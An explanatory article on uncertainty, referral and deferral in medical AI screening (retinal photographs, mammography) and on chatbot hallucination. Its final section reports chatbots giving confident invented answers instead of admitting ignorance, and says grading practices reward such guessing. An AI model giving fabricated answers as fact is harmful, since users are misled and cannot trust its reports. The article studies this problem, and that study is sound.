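| Total uncertainty | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Aleatoric part | 0.73 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0.26 bits | 0 |

How the second patient is handled depends on the measure of uncertainty. Leibig and colleagues ranked photographs by standard deviation, which is zero here, so their method would class this case among the most certain even though the network's estimated chance of disease is 43%. Both cases are highly uncertain when measured by total entropy.

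A 50% threshold is convenient for counting right answers but would be a poor choice for a clinic, because a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. If the harm of a missed case is set at 100 and that of an appointment at 20, then by Chow's reasoning anyone above 20% should see a specialist, which includes both patients. This calculation uses only the mean. The interval is more useful for deciding what kind of second look would help. A wide interval suggests that the network has learned too little about such photographs, and a specialist who has seen many of them may be able to make the diagnosis. When all the readings agree on 43%, the photograph itself may lack the necessary detail, like the cheque with the washed-out digit, and another kind of examination could help more than a second opinion.

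### The referral experiments

Researchers test whether a network's uncertainty is useful by removing the most uncertain images from a set of graded photographs, as if they had gone to a specialist, and measuring performance on the rest. They call this *referral*. It corresponds to deferral, except that no specialist takes part in the experiments.

Leibig and colleagues set the pattern for later studies in 2017, using photographs from a public competition, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. They ranked the photographs by uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout, the network's ordinary output, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a spread to each prediction. Dropout gave the best ranking. In detecting any retinopathy, the network was about 87% accurate on all the photographs and about 90% accurate on those left after the most uncertain 20% were referred. Out of 100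 photographs, the network would get about 13 wrong, and referring 20 would remove about five of those errors and leave about eight. The error rate was roughly 25% among the referred photographs and 10% among the rest.

The ranking also worked on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. Leibig and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the more severe disease, the AUC rose from 0.955 to 0.978 after 30% of cases were referred. In several of their tests, the networks met the British screening standard with at most 20% of cases referred. That standard requires 85% *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients a test detects, and 80% *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears.

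Filos, Farquhar and colleagues compared more methods on the same American photographs in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019). They then tested the networks on photographs from India, where the clinics used different equipment and the population was different. The networks had to detect moderate or worse disease, and the photographs were ranked by total entropy. The table gives accuracy on the photographs that remained after referral.

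| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 88.1% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble with dropout | 85.3% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |

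Without referral, the methods were about equally accurate, so the differences in the other columns come mainly from how well each one ranked its errors. The comparison between the ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout is especially clean, because Filos and colleagues used the same trained networks for both and left dropout on for only one of them. That change alone raised accuracy after referral from 86.1% to 91.3%. These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 19% of the American test photographs showed moderate or worse disease, so a program that labelled every eye healthy would have been right 81% of the time.

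These results suggested that referral would still help in a new country, but a larger comparison had different results. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) used a network about ten times the size and tested six methods, each alone and in ensembles of three. On American photographs, referral worked well. Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy rose from 90.9% with no referral to 97.4% when half the photographs were referred.

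Band and colleagues then tried two kinds of unfamiliar photograph. In one test, they trained the networks only on eyes with at most moderate disease, then showed them severe cases. Referral still worked, and dropout reached 100% accuracy after about half the images were referred. Severe retinopathy often looks like a stronger version of moderate retinopathy, so what the networks had learned still helped. But several methods gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases they missed, so in a clinic those patients would not be referred to a specialist.

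In the other test, which used the Indian photographs, referral made most methods worse. The table shows AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than chance.

| Method | US: none, 50%, 70% referred | India: none, 50%, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4, 91.1, 94.9 | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4, 95.3, 97.4 | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3, 91.7, 95.0 | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 |
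| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3, 85.5, 88.2 | 91.4, 93.8, 93.0 |

Without referral, the networks scored better on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. But among the 30% of Indian photographs about which the ordinary network was surest, it could barely tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. Mean-field variational inference was the only one of these four methods whose AUC did not fall sharply, but it was the weakest on American photographs, so a developer with only American data would have had no reason to choose it. Much of the problem did not show up in accuracy, which for Monte Carlo dropout rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%, as the AUC fell sharply.

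Filos and colleagues had found dropout helpful on the same Indian collection, measured by both AUC and accuracy. The two teams used different networks, prepared the photographs differently and drew different numbers of samples (100 passes in the earlier study, five in the later one). Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A clinic that plans to rely on referral therefore needs to test the complete system on graded photographs from its own cameras and patients.

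Young's 2026 proof about ensembles is another reason to run such a test, since a narrow interval doesn't show that the network has seen enough similar eyes. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective trials of AEYE-DS, a device that reads photographs without a specialist. The trials included more than 1,200 patients in all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) argues that removing clinicians lets a programme screen more patients, but also removes the corrections from which a system could keep learning.

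### A device that asks for another photograph

The first of these autonomous devices was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, making it the first AI in any field of medicine that could diagnose without a clinician's interpretation. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) also lists EyeArt and AEYE-DS as cleared systems. Primary care staff operate LumineticsCore, which sends its results straight to the patient's electronic record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023).

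The device contains two separate algorithms. One checks whether the photographs show the right parts of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. The other looks for signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the operator takes two photographs of each eye and submits all four. If the quality is too low, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has up to three more attempts. The final output is "insufficient quality" only if these also fail.

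If the photographs pass, the device always reports either disease detected or disease not detected, even when the eye is borderline. Disease here means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The patient with readings from 4% to 91% would get a definite answer from such a device, and the clinic would never learn that the result was uncertain.

IDx, the maker, funded the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more extensive images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded these for the reference diagnosis. Sensitivity was 87.2%, above the trial's target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%.

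The device gave no result for 33 (4%) of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis. Repeated attempts kept this share low, since only about 65% of participants succeeded on the first try, and 24% needed eye drops. Cataracts, which cloud the lens in front of the retina, made it harder to get good photographs, so failures are more likely in patients who already have another eye problem.

Ten of the 33 participants without a result had the disease, a slightly higher share than among those who got one. The published sensitivity covers only the 198 diseased patients with a result, of whom the device detected 173. If we include the other ten and nobody follows them up, screening finds 173 of 208, or 83%. If all ten see an eye doctor who recognises the disease, it finds 183, or 88%. Whether screening meets the trial's 85% target therefore depends on what the clinic does after a refusal.

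Photographs may be worse in everyday practice than in a trial. In a comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% of those from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. The maker has since tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera that needs only one picture per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the new version's quality check as essentially the same as the original's.

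### Rejected photographs in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google's field study in Thailand, shows how a quality check can cause problems when a clinic is short of time, light and specialists. Researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using Google's system to screen for diabetic eye disease. The country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients each year.

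Beede and colleagues found that, before Google's system arrived, nurses emailed batches of apparently normal photographs to an ophthalmologist and usually received the results one to two weeks later. They sent suspicious ones by instant message and typically waited days. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. Google's system could in principle give a result within ten minutes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy.

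In the clinics, however, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some rejections were deliberately cautious, since a blur or dark patch might hide a part of the eye that matters for the diagnosis.

At first, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing photographs to get the system to accept them. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each image. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the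 clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

The Thai rejection rate can't be compared directly with the 4% in the American trial, because it counts images, while the 4% counts patients after as many as six attempts. The American operators also had trouble with about a third of their patients on the first attempt, but they had more time for eye drops and retakes than the Thai nurses, who had a queue of patients.

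Rejecting images can overload specialists, a harm that developers miss if they count only wrong diagnoses. If Thailand reached its goal of 2.7 million screenings a year and one patient in five needed a specialist because of a bad photograph, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 extra patients a year. In Chow's terms, the cost of a rejection includes the patient's lost day's wages and the appointment that a sicker patient could have had. A quality threshold that makes sense in a laboratory may therefore be much too strict for a rural clinic.

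During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a visit was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system's abstention thus became a deferral. A specialist may be able to use an imperfect photograph that the system rejects, especially with the patient's history at hand. Abràmoff, then chief executive of IDx, similarly told MIT Technology Review that clinics need a process for discussing sources of uncertainty instead of simply rejecting them.

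When the system did work, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Several hoped its results would support their own readings, which they felt doctors tended to dismiss.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a larger Thai study of Google's system, covered 7,651 patients. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study didn't test whether the system could safely work alone. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened vision. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some for ungradable images or poor eyesight rather than retinopathy.

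### Who answers for the diagnosis

When a specialist checks every image, that specialist can be held responsible for a missed case. With LumineticsCore, nobody at the clinic has interpreted the photographs, and the primary care doctor may not know how to. The manufacturer has therefore accepted liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls innovative but exceptional.

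The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, wants this to be the rule. Its policy summary, *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), states that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. They should also carry suitable insurance and include the commitment in their agreements with users. The AMA reasons that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. If a hospital or insurer forces doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing a risk, the AMA would make that organisation liable instead. The maker of LumineticsCore, now called Digital Diagnostics, welcomed the policy.

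The policy isn't law, and it serves the AMA's members, who would rather not pay for a machine's mistakes. There is still a good argument for it, because the maker can inspect the algorithm and change its threshold, which a clinic can't do, and can spread the cost of rare errors over all its customers. Liability also gives the maker a reason to choose the threshold carefully. But if the maker pays only for wrong diagnoses, rejecting more photographs may be the cheapest way to reduce what it owes.

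The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) repeats the demand on developers but holds physicians ultimately responsible for selecting and using devices appropriately. It expects the courts to settle most questions of liability, and warns that doctors who claim they didn't know how a system works will probably have a weaker defence. In June 2026, the AMA adopted new policies saying that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. These policies deal with clinical decision support and insurers' coverage decisions, so they don't necessarily rule out autonomous eye screening, but the principle is in tension with a device designed to work without a doctor reading the images.

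None of this clearly protects the patient whose photographs the device has rejected. The AMA's rule covers system failure and misdiagnosis, but a device that reports insufficient quality has made no diagnosis and has arguably worked as intended. The clinic then has to arrange an examination, and the patient has to attend it. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, which is the main reason for putting a camera in the primary care office. If only half of the 33 patients without a result went to an eye doctor, about five people with the disease would leave the screening programme undiagnosed, and none of these cases would be recorded as a device error.

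## Breast screening: dividing cases between AI and radiologists

The autonomous eye-screening device never passes a borderline case to a specialist because the clinics that use it have none on hand, but breast screening programmes already have specialists. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and the programme *recalls* her for further tests if they find something suspicious. Only about six in every 1,000 women screened in Germany turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images, and many countries have too few radiologists. An AI could clear the images it rates as normal with high confidence and leave the rest to radiologists, but someone has to decide which images to leave.

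### Comparing two error rates

Under Chow's rule, a machine hands over a case when its chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold. In *learning to defer*, the threshold changes from case to case, because it depends on how likely the human is to be wrong about that case. The system pays for its own error when it answers and for the human's error when it defers:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\bigr]$$

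Here $x$ is the case, $y$ is the truth, $\hat y(x)$ is the AI's answer and $m$ is the human's. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, derive the rule that minimises this loss, which is to defer when

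$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)>\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the human's chance of being right, and the right side is an ideally calibrated AI's confidence in its best guess. If the AI is 70% sure and radiologists get such cases right 60% of the time, the AI should keep the case even though it is not very sure, because in 100 such cases it would make 30 errors and the radiologists would make 40.

The rule can also take away cases in which the AI is fairly confident. Imagine 300 mammograms of three kinds:

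| Kind of mammogram (100 of each) | AI right | Radiologists right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 | 97 | AI |
| Murky | 70 | 60 | AI |
| Unusual | 80 | 90 | Radiologists |

The AI alone would make 51 errors, the radiologists alone 53, and the deferral rule 41. No threshold on the AI's confidence can do as well, because the murky cases have the lowest confidence and are always the first sent to the radiologists. A threshold of 75% sends only those cases and produces 61 errors, more than the AI or the radiologists would make alone.

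This example counts all errors equally, but a real system should give missed cancers more weight than unnecessary recalls and account for radiologists' time. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the loss with a fixed penalty for each deferral. If that penalty is 5% of the penalty for an error, the system should defer only when the radiologist is more accurate than the AI by over five percentage points.

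Training such a system requires past cases with both the human's answer and the correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds a "defer" output alongside the network's possible answers. Training raises that output on cases the human got right, and the system defers when it is the highest output.

The system can't always identify the cases where a radiologist would be more accurate, because the radiologist may have information that isn't in the image. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of a group of mammograms. Radiologists are right 95% of the time when the woman has described a symptom and 40% of the time when she hasn't. Half of the women have described one, so the radiologists' average is 67.5%, and the system assigns every case to the AI. If the system had the symptom information, it could assign that half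 to radiologists and raise the overall accuracy to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that training can't remove this kind of loss while the system lacks the information.

Choosing one decision-maker can also waste what the other knows. In an example by Pugnana and colleagues, the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts. The AI knows one and the human knows the other. Each is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, but anyone who knows both facts is always right. This is a reason to show radiologists what the AI found, though they may then simply follow it.

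### Decision referral and CoDoC

Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 experiments on referring eye photographs, later worked on mammograms at Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed *decision referral*, a scheme with two thresholds. The AI clears every examination that scores below the lower threshold and flags every one that scores above the upper threshold. It refers the rest to a radiologist without showing its own assessment.

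The team, which Vara funded, used nearly 1.2 million past examinations from eight German screening sites. Two of the sites supplied only test data, and the results there were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist overall but better on the examinations it was surest about. Its AUC was 0.951 on all the examinations and 0.982 on those it kept, and it correctly cleared 63% of the total. However, this was a simulation in which radiologists accepted all of the AI's confident results. The data also included only cancers that screening had found, so the study couldn't measure what happens to cancers that both radiologists miss.

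A year later, Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, which is closer to the learning-to-defer rule. It uses past cases to learn the AI scores at which clinicians are more accurate than the AI, and it defers to clinicians at those scores. On data from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed the same share of cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. This test was also retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the system.

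### PRAIM and MASAI

Two large studies have since used AI in working screening programmes, but neither let it clear a woman without a radiologist. One, PRAIM, followed Vara's software in routine German screening from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose images were read by 119 radiologists.

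The software applied decision referral's two thresholds to a score between 0 and 1. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" and assigned the most suspicious 1.5% to a "safety net". It left the others unclassified. If a radiologist judged a safety-net examination unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal, and a consensus conference made the final decision on recalls.

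Sweden's MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara program scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7% of the group. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were instructed to look at the images before turning on the AI's marks. They were also instructed to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

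| | PRAIM: AI | PRAIM: no AI | MASAI: AI | MASAI: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | 30.5% | 25.5% |

Cancer detection rose with AI by 18% in PRAIM and 29% in MASAI, and neither study found a statistically significant change in recalls. In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected than the control group and only seven more false positives. Radiologists did 61,248 readings for the AI group and 109,692 for the control group, a reduction of 44% per woman.

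The MASAI figures are more reliable, because the PRAIM radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some of them used it to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, and the table shows the corrected PRAIM rates. Before the correction, the detection rate per 1,000 was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical adjustment. The same method found almost no effect in a placebo analysis, where there was no real effect, which supports the adjustment but can't replace randomisation.

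PRAIM also didn't measure how much work the AI saved, since two radiologists read everything. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations with a normal tag. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and cancer detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had a normal tag and found cancer in 20 of them. Clearing those examinations automatically would have spared about 94 healthy women a recall for each cancer missed.

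### Cancers found between screenings

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an abnormal growth still confined to the milk ducts, may or may not become invasive. In PRAIM, which found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, it accounted for about 60% of the increase, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The MASAI result is more encouraging, because 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase.

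A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's main goal was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, which it did. The result doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, although the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

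Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the additional cancers found at screening. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer that appeared later. Because assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of these may otherwise have appeared after the two years, some may never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Results from the next screening rounds would help separate these explanations.

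### Following the AI's label

In both studies the AI could influence the radiologists who made the decision. This was intended in MASAI, where Hernström and colleagues hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. The radiologists did not always follow the score. They recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

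PRAIM's safety net showed its alert only after the radiologist's first judgement, so the alert could not influence that judgement. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

The normal tag is riskier, because radiologists saw it in their list before they opened the images. Among examinations with a normal tag, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group. Too much trust in the tag could explain this difference, but so could radiologists moving doubtful examinations to the other viewer. The counts are also small, at 20 and 25 cancers. Radiologists in the two groups sent almost the same share of these examinations to a consensus conference (5.2% and 5.1%),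 which is some evidence against carelessness. Experiments on overreliance can test such effects more directly.

### Tired readers and harder cases

A deferral rule needs an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, which can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops, in which specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Among 100 healthy women, that means 28 false alarms instead of 17. If a radiologist's accuracy on some group of mammograms also fell from 83% to 72%, and the AI was right about 75% of them, the rule should assign those cases to the radiologist in the early morning and to the AI in the late morning.

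Mou and colleagues built a system whose rule for deferring cases to a human changes over time. Its recurrent network carries information from one case to the next and also receives a record of whether the human got the most recent deferred cases right. They tested it on chest X-rays with simulated radiologists who tired over each working day and partly recovered after breaks. It reached an average AUC of 0.836 on one schedule and 0.806 on another, compared with 0.792 and 0.774 for a standard deferral system. The researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital could be smaller.

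A separate test used the real answers of three people who had sorted small photographs. The system was more accurate than the standard one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to be certain. In simulations of these people, hiding all feedback about their accuracy lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, because the network had already learned when each person tended to tire. Feedback mattered more when a person departed from the usual pattern.

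This is a problem in breast screening, where it can take two years to learn that a radiologist missed a cancer. The system also gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring cases to a tired radiologist, it may not detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring some cases to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and that a system which takes over from tired people reduces human oversight when the system may be wrong.

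Deferral also changes which cases reach the radiologists. Suppose they read 99% of the easiest 60% of mammograms correctly and 89% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 95%. Once the AI takes the easy cases, their error rate rises from 5% to 11%, even though they read the remaining cases as well as before. A developer who uses the old 95% average to set the deferral rule will overestimate their accuracy on the harder cases and defer too much. A manager who compares their new error rate with the AI's will underestimate their skill, because the AI handles the easier cases.

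If radiologists read only the examinations without a normal tag, they would see cancer more often. In PRAIM, these examinations contained about 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group as a whole. They also took longer to read, an average of 67 seconds each, compared with 39 seconds for examinations with a normal tag. Removing the examinations with a normal tag, which made up 59% of the group, would therefore save only about 46% of the reading time.

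### When a second opinion changes the decision

A radiologist can know more than the AI without improving the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure the value of a human opinion by the loss it avoids. Let $a_x$ be the best action on the AI's assessment alone, $b_{x,h}$ the probabilities after the human gives opinion $h$, and $\ell(a,b)$ the expected loss from action $a$ under probabilities $b$. In terms of losses, the value of asking is

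$$\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[\ell(a_x,b_{x,h})-\min_a \ell(a,b_{x,h})\bigr]$$

The expected value of asking a radiologist is zero if no opinion they might give would change the best action. Suppose a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, so the programme should recall any woman whose risk is above 5%. The AI estimates one woman's risk at 40%, and a radiologist who thinks the growth is harmless lowers the estimate to 10%. The programme should still recall her. For another woman, the AI's estimate is 6% and the radiologist lowers it to 3%. This opinion changes the estimate much less, but it spares her a recall and reduces the expected loss from 0.97 to 0.57, where an unnecessary recall counts as a loss of 1.

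Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using five radiologists' readings for five conditions. They looked at the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed most. When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, 97% of these disagreements would not have changed the best action. The researchers chose that weighting as a negative control, and screening has the opposite priorities. When a missed disease was counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, the share was 28%, and when the two were counted as equally bad, it was 11%.

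The researchers also compared ways of choosing cases for review when radiologists have time for only 10% of them. With all errors weighted equally, choosing by the expected value of a radiologist's opinion produced a gain of 0.088 per case, against 0.074 for choosing the cases nearest the decision threshold. With missed disease weighted more heavily, the gains were 0.100 and 0.097. A screening programme might therefore lose little by choosing the cases nearest the threshold, which is simpler because it doesn't require a model of each radiologist. Either method would leave out cases in which the AI is confidently wrong and the developer has underestimated how much weight a radiologist's opinion should have.

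### Who signs the reading

In PRAIM, two radiologists reported on every examination regardless of the AI's tag, and a head radiologist took part in each consensus conference. In MASAI, a single radiologist read about 92% of the examinations in the AI group. That radiologist could still take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, but no second reader routinely checked for oversights.

Under decision referral or CoDoC, no radiologist would sign the examinations that the AI clears. The screening programme or the software company would have to take responsibility for any cancer missed in them, as the maker of the autonomous eye device accepts liability for its diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal implications to be assessed first, and then guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading.

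As long as a radiologist signs off on a case, the AI's result can be used as evidence against her. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had not used AI. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

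PRAIM's radiologists left a record of this kind each time they rejected one of the 1,156 alerts. A jury that saw only the one alert that proved right might not realise how often such alerts are wrong. Even among the alerts that radiologists accepted, about four in five did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Fear of a lawsuit could push radiologists to recall every woman the AI flags, and screening would then lose the benefit of their judgement. In MASAI, the radiologists chose not to recall about 400 women in the highest-risk group. Recalling them would have increased the AI group's recalls by 36%.

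## Chatbots that may answer "I don't know"

A woman whose mammogram an AI leaves to a radiologist still gets a diagnosis, but when a chatbot declines a factual question, usually nobody takes over and the user has to look elsewhere. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, which can be the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots replied that it didn't know. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

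Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods *hallucinations*. The paper, published in Nature, traces them to the statistics of learning from text and to how developers grade their models. Three of its four writers have worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### Facts that appear only once

A chatbot starts out as a *pretrained* model, which learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. After "the capital of France is", the text nearly always continues with "Paris", so the model learns that answer. After "was born on", the text continues with a date, so the model learns to write a date there even for a person whose birthday it has never seen. The best it can do for that person is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so whichever date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

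In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Nobody can count the facts missing from the training text, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how common they are. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people who appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about someone new. The model could only guess those dates, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. National capitals appear many times, so by the same reasoning, the model should make few errors about them.

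The model can be right about facts that appear only once in its training text and still make errors. The paper's supplement describes a model that memorises every fact in that text, guesses only about the others, and still has an error rate close to 20%.

The exact bound subtracts a correction for sample size. With a million training examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share of one-off facts guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, the correction shrinks to half a percentage point. The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the training text contains no errors, though errors in the text would presumably raise the error rate. Miao and Kearns (2026), whom Kalai and colleagues cite, largely confirmed the relationship in experiments.

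One-off facts don't explain every hallucination. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores these references less reliably than a database would. Chatbots have also miscounted the letters in a word, because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

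### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

A more general theorem in the paper compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half random false ones. Use the model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible false statements. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share that this test sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of false statements in the model's own writing is

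$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the $1/|E|$ threshold.

For an unknown birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the false ones, so the test is wrong half the time. The right date and "I don't know" are both valid answers, and the other 364 dates are false. If $\delta$ is zero, the error rate is at least $1-2/364$, or about 99.5%.

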